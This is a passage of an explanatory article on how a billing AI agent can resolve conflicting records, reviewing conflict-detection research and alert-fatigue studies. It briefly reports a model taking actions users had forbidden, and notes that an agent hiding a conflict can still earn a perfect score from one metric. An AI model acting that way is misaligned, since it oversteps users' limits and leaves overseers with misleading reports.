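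Some fields have to come from the same record. If the street comes from one record and the city from another, the merged address may not exist. Informatica, another maker of this software, therefore has separate rules for single fields and for groups of fields. A subscription's status, cancellation date and next billing date should form such a group, since an "active" status combined with a cancellation date from another system could mislead an agent more than either original record.

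A company can put its table of rules in the agent's prompt, but each rule should cover only the facts it is meant for. The blanket rule that Pandey tested also led one model to take actions that users had forbidden. A separate program can apply the table more reliably than a model can, but it should also pass the rejected value to the agent so that the agent can detect the conflict.

Even a good precedence table has only one rule per field. If the company had decided that the database field wins for account status, following the table would still mean billing every customer whose cancellation was recorded only in the notes.

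### Detecting and classifying the conflict

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, choose the rule after examining the disagreement. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Detect.** A small classifier compares every pair of retrieved documents. With five documents there are ten pairs. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, a language model examines the pair instead.
2. **Classify.** The system labels each conflict as factual, temporal or a difference of opinion.
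3. **Resolve.** For a factual conflict, it picks the document with the best credibility score. For a temporal one, it prefers the latest source. For a difference of opinion, it keeps all the views.
4. **Generate.** GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that names its sources, mentions the conflict and indicates how confident it is.

The credibility score combines authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. A language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on all five, and the system gives more weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. If authority and recency were the only criteria, and two records scored 0.9 and 0.3 for authority and 0.8 and 0.6 for recency, authority would get about 93% of the weight and recency 7%.

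This weighting is questionable, because a large difference in a score doesn't make that score more reliable. If the account changed last week, recency should matter more than authority, however close the two recency scores are. The consistency score also favours a claim that several documents have copied, although removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%. On 200 factual conflicts, the method chose the source that human judges preferred 82.7% of the time. Simply asking a language model to choose matched the judges 78.3% of the time, or in about nine fewer cases.

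The main test compared ConflictRAG with six other methods, all using the same documents and model. The table shows the share of correct answers for ConflictRAG, ordinary RAG and the best of the other five methods, which was a single prompt that asked the model to find, classify and resolve any conflicts.

| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
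| Single prompt about conflicts | 63.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

The single prompt accounts for about 70% of the improvement over ordinary RAG. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers, and ConflictRAG's layout seems to have raised its scores, because removing the annotations from finished answers lowered them by 2.2 to 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues put ConflictRAG's remaining lead over the single prompt at 3.1 to 3.7 points. A company with an older system could therefore get much of the benefit by changing its prompt.

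On NQ-Conflict, removing detection from the system lowered accuracy by 16.6 points, removing resolution lowered it by 13.2, and removing classification lowered it by 7.9. Removing the conflict annotations lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but the transparency score fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A company that judged its system only by correct answers might remove the annotations as useless, and its users would no longer learn about conflicts.

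The classifier is mainly there to save money when comparing many pairs, and it makes detection less accurate (90.8% for the combined method, against 95.1% for a language model alone). With one field and one note, there is only one pair to compare, so the agent may as well use the language model alone. The classifier also identified the right type of conflict only 74.3% of the time. If it mistakes an outdated status for a factual conflict, the system may pick the source with more authority instead of the current one.

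### Signals about the conflict

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give the model numerical signals and let it use them as it writes. Their system, TCR, deals with conflicts between retrieved text and a model's own knowledge. It calculates three scores:

- whether the text is about the same subject as the question;
- whether the two are factually consistent;
- whether the model can probably answer the question from memory.

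To separate the first two scores, the researchers trained two encoders, programs that turn sentences into lists of numbers. For each fact, they used a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. The first encoder learned to place the paraphrase and the contradiction near the original, since all three have the same subject. The second learned to keep only the paraphrase close. A small network then converts the scores into extra input for the language model, whose weights stay the same.

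With Llama 3 8B, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 79.1 for the best existing method and 71.2 for a plain prompt. When three models answered real questions using the top Google result, TCR beat the best alternative by 3.6, 0.2 and 3.4 percentage points.

Its headline claim about misleading text is harder to accept. The abstract reports that TCR reduced the rate at which such text overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 points. The results table labels this measure "lower is better", yet on one test TCR scores 61.9 and the plain prompt 19.5. The label may be backwards, since the table bolds the highest scores as the best. But then the improvement on that test is 42.4 points, and none of the six comparisons in the table gives 29.3.

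Pham Van and Tran retested TCR with Llama 3.1 8B on their own questions. TCR scored 17.0 per hundred questions, counted as correct answers minus wrong ones, while the same model with an ordinary prompt scored 27.5.

The third signal would not help with the invoice, because a model cannot answer from memory whether a particular customer cancelled. It is more useful to check separately whether the field and the note are about the same subject and whether they agree. "Active" and "cancelled on 5 March" are about the same subject and disagree, while a note about a delivery is about a different subject and should not trigger a warning.

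### Supplying a prior

Pham Van and Tran trace the weakness of these methods to a direction fixed in advance. In round numbers, suppose a method that follows the retrieved text scores 70 when the text is right and −60 when it is wrong. If the text is right in a share π of cases, the method's average score is:

70π − 60(1 − π) = 130π − 60

This is a straight line, like the 2*f* − 1 calculated earlier for always following the field. A method that ignores the text and scores 0 in both cases gives a flat line. The lines cross where π is about 0.46. A system that knows π can use the method that scores 0 below that point and the other method above it, so it never scores lower than either method alone. With more methods to choose from, the best score becomes a curve that bends upwards, and a fixed method can match it only at some values of π.

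The system therefore needs an estimate of π, its prior, as well as evidence about the particular conflict. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

This makes it easy to move a system to a new setting. If it learned its probabilities where the share of correct texts was π₀, and the share is now π, the correction is:

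new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of π − log-odds of π₀

Pham Van and Tran trained their selector, which makes the final choice, on data where 25% of the texts were right. Suppose it gives the text's answer a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Under the scoring rule, the selector should not commit to that answer. In a company where 90% of texts are right, the prior odds are 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3, which is 27 times higher. The odds for the same answer become 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%, and the selector should commit. Where only 10% of texts are right, the probability falls to 18%.

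To assess the model's own claims, the system prompts it six times for relevant facts from memory before it answers. A claim that appears every time is more likely to be true than one that appears once. A small trained network uses this and other signals to assign each claim a confidence. The model then takes the claims together with the retrieved text and sets out what each source implies. The selector corrects for the prior and commits to the best answer if its probability is above one half.

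### Results and what carries over

The main test, GRACE, pairs each question with four versions of the retrieved facts. The first is correct, the second lacks the crucial fact, the third contains a wrong answer, and the fourth contains both the right and the wrong answer. The system's average score across the four versions was 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods.

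The researchers also mixed correct and wrong versions in different proportions and told the system the true share. Its lead over the best existing method was:

| Share of correct texts | Lead with Qwen | Lead with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 25% | 25.8 points | 11.7 points |
| 50% | 21.3 points | 4.4 points |

The lead disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the text is already the right policy. These conditions favour the system, because the researchers developed it on these questions and a company rarely knows the true share.

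They then finalized the system and their predictions before testing it on other data. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain altered facts, it beat ten of eleven methods with Qwen and tied with the other. With Llama it scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions scored −9.5. The selector was also overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On housing-law questions, which the model mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

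The last result matters most for the invoice, because the system's gain comes from using what the model learned in training, which includes nothing about the customer. A company that installs the system to read billing records should not expect a 16-point lead.

The mathematics does carry over, because it applies to any two sources. For example, the correction formula reproduces an earlier result. When the share of customers who have cancelled rises from 5% to 20%, the prior odds increase by a factor of 4.75, and the probability for the disputed account rises from 49% to 82%.

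The formula is exact only if nothing but the share has changed. If staff at an office also write cancellation notes more carelessly, a note there is weaker evidence, and the formula would give wrong answers. The company would have to measure the likelihood ratio of notes from that office again.

### Measuring success

A correct choice of source is only part of success, since an agent can choose correctly and still hide the conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether a written answer reflects disagreement among its sources. A model splits the answer into separate claims and labels each source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

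CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = average over claims of: contradicting sources / (supporting + contradicting sources)

A source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a sentence that covers both sides can avoid a penalty. Here is how the scores could work for the disputed account:

| Agent's report | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| "The customer is active." | 1 | 0.5 |
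| "The field shows active, but a note records a cancellation," treated as one claim | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into two claims | Up to 1 | Up to 0.5 |
| "I sent the invoice." | 0 | 0 |

The third row describes a weakness that Liu and colleagues suspect in their own results. They asked three models for 100 reports each on disputed subjects. Detailed instructions to name sources and point out conflicts lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The models may have followed the instructions by writing sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y", which the method can split into two one-sided claims.

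The fourth row is a more serious problem for agents. A report that leaves out the account's status has no claim in conflict, so silent resolution gets a perfect score. The method also treats all sources as equally reliable and independent. If software copies the note, two sources support "the customer cancelled" and one contradicts it, so the CS-R for that claim improves from 0.5 to 0.33 without any new evidence.

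The method is more convincing as a detector. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it correctly judged whether there was a conflict in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. Telling a model about the detected conflicts also improved its answers to two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Among the questions with detected conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first answered 171 correctly and 50 wrongly. On a second attempt, it corrected 37 of the 50 but got five of the 171 wrong. GPT-4.1-mini corrected 16 answers and got eight wrong that it had first answered correctly.

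A company would need to test the billing agent on cases the company has already checked, and measure at least four things: how often the agent chose the right status, how often it reported a real conflict, how often it reported a false one, and whether the records were correct afterwards. ConflictScore could help measure how often the agent reported real conflicts, provided the test also penalised reports that omit the status.

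### Auditing each record

DataRecycle, the system from Liu and colleagues that builds tables from web pages, adds a check before any source wins. It asks a model why each extracted value differs from the others, and responds according to the cause:

| Cause | Response | Equivalent for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | Discard the value | The note belongs to another J. Smith |
| Extraction error | Extract it again | A program read 5 March as 3 May |
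| Ambiguous definition | Ask the user | "Active" means paid up until the end of the month |
| Real contradiction | Keep both values | The customer cancelled, but nobody changed the status |

The researchers tested this step on 547 records, 200 of which contained errors they had added. Accuracy ranged from 91.0% for GPT-4o-mini to 98.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Calling every record correct would have scored roughly 63%, so the models were clearly finding errors. However, the test counts a value as correct if it matches its source and the question, even if the source is wrong, so the scores don't show how well the models would identify the true status.

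The audit is still a useful addition to ConflictRAG's method because it applies to each record separately. If one note is about the wrong customer, the agent can remove it and keep the rest, instead of giving the whole set of records a single label.

### A design for the cancelled account

The billing agent could combine these ideas as follows.

The agent stores both the field's value and the note's, each with its source and time, and leaves the field unchanged until someone confirms the status.

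| | Field | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Active | Customer cancelled |
| Written by | Migration program | Support employee |
| Written on | 12 March | 5 March |
| Based on | Old billing system | Phone call |
| Last checked with the customer | Unknown | 5 March |

The record should also include an integrity label showing who could have written each value. The agent then runs the checks in DataRecycle's table, such as whether "active" means only that the customer has paid until the end of the month.

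The AI should **check a third source**, ideally one that doesn't copy the other two, such as whether the customer has logged in since 5 March. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of active customers and 5% of cancelled customers have logged in since then, and that logins are independent of the field and the note given the customer's true status. The probability that this customer cancelled then falls from 49% to 7% if they have logged in and rises to 69% if they haven't.

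With the earlier costs, phoning the customer is cheapest at 7%, and holding the invoice without a call is cheapest at 69%. Across all 3,681 customers with the same pair of records, the login check reduces calls to about 1,220 and the total cost from 7,362 to about 6,200. If customers who have cancelled can still log in until the end of the month, the check is much weaker and the company should use different rates.

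The agent doesn't close the account on this evidence, because closing it is hard to undo. It also sets a date for reviewing the held invoice, because the payment is lost if nobody returns to it.

The agent reports both values to the employee who assigned the task and makes a specific request: "I held the invoice for customer 4471. The billing field shows active, but I don't know when it was last checked. A support note from 5 March records a cancellation by phone, and the customer has not logged in since. Please confirm the status by Friday." The message should go to an employee with access to the account, since anyone could phone and claim to be the customer.

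The system should log each decision, including the records the agent read, the rates and rules it used, its action and, later, the confirmed status. If a customer complains, staff can then see that the agent had read the note.

### Whether people will read the flags

The main objection to this design is that people who get too many warnings stop reading them. This *alert fatigue* is a long-standing problem in hospitals, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At one large hospital, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

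By those figures, fewer than four of the 48 alerts were important. If the redesign kept all of them, about one alert in three would now be important, up from one in twelve.

The number of alerts also seems to matter. A British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and it can't show that the extra alerts caused the difference, because nurses on busier wards may have less time for each alert.

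*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override isn't always a sign of fatigue. The alert may be a duplicate, or the doctor may have a good reason to continue. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses to doubtful evidence, if the doctors carried them out.

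The hospital evidence is therefore a reason to send fewer and better flags, and it doesn't justify silence. A billing agent could set its threshold by the stakes:

- It stops and asks a person before closing an account or taking another step that is hard to undo.
- It holds a disputed invoice and adds it to one daily list, grouped by cause.
- It only logs harmless differences, such as "5 March" and "early March".

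Reviews of hospital alerts recommend similar tiers, but each supporting study covered a single site. A company could also avoid repeating a flag that an employee has already answered. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that doctors were more likely to accept an alert when more time had passed since the last prescription, and suggests letting them postpone the alert for a year. For an account, the agent should repeat the flag sooner if new evidence arrives.

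An agent's default action when nobody responds to a flag matters more than the flag's wording. Suppose employees respond to only 13% of flags, and each response costs 2 and settles the matter. If the probability of cancellation is 49%, an agent that sends the invoice by default has an expected cost of 17.3, compared with 2.5 for one that holds it by default.

Choosing which flags to remove is difficult because doctors disagree about which alerts are safe to drop, according to *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*. The paper describes one project that predicted with 91–96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override. But a program trained on overrides learns which alerts people ignore, and tired employees may ignore important ones. The company can test its threshold by having someone check a random sample of the conflicts that the agent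 logged but did not flag.
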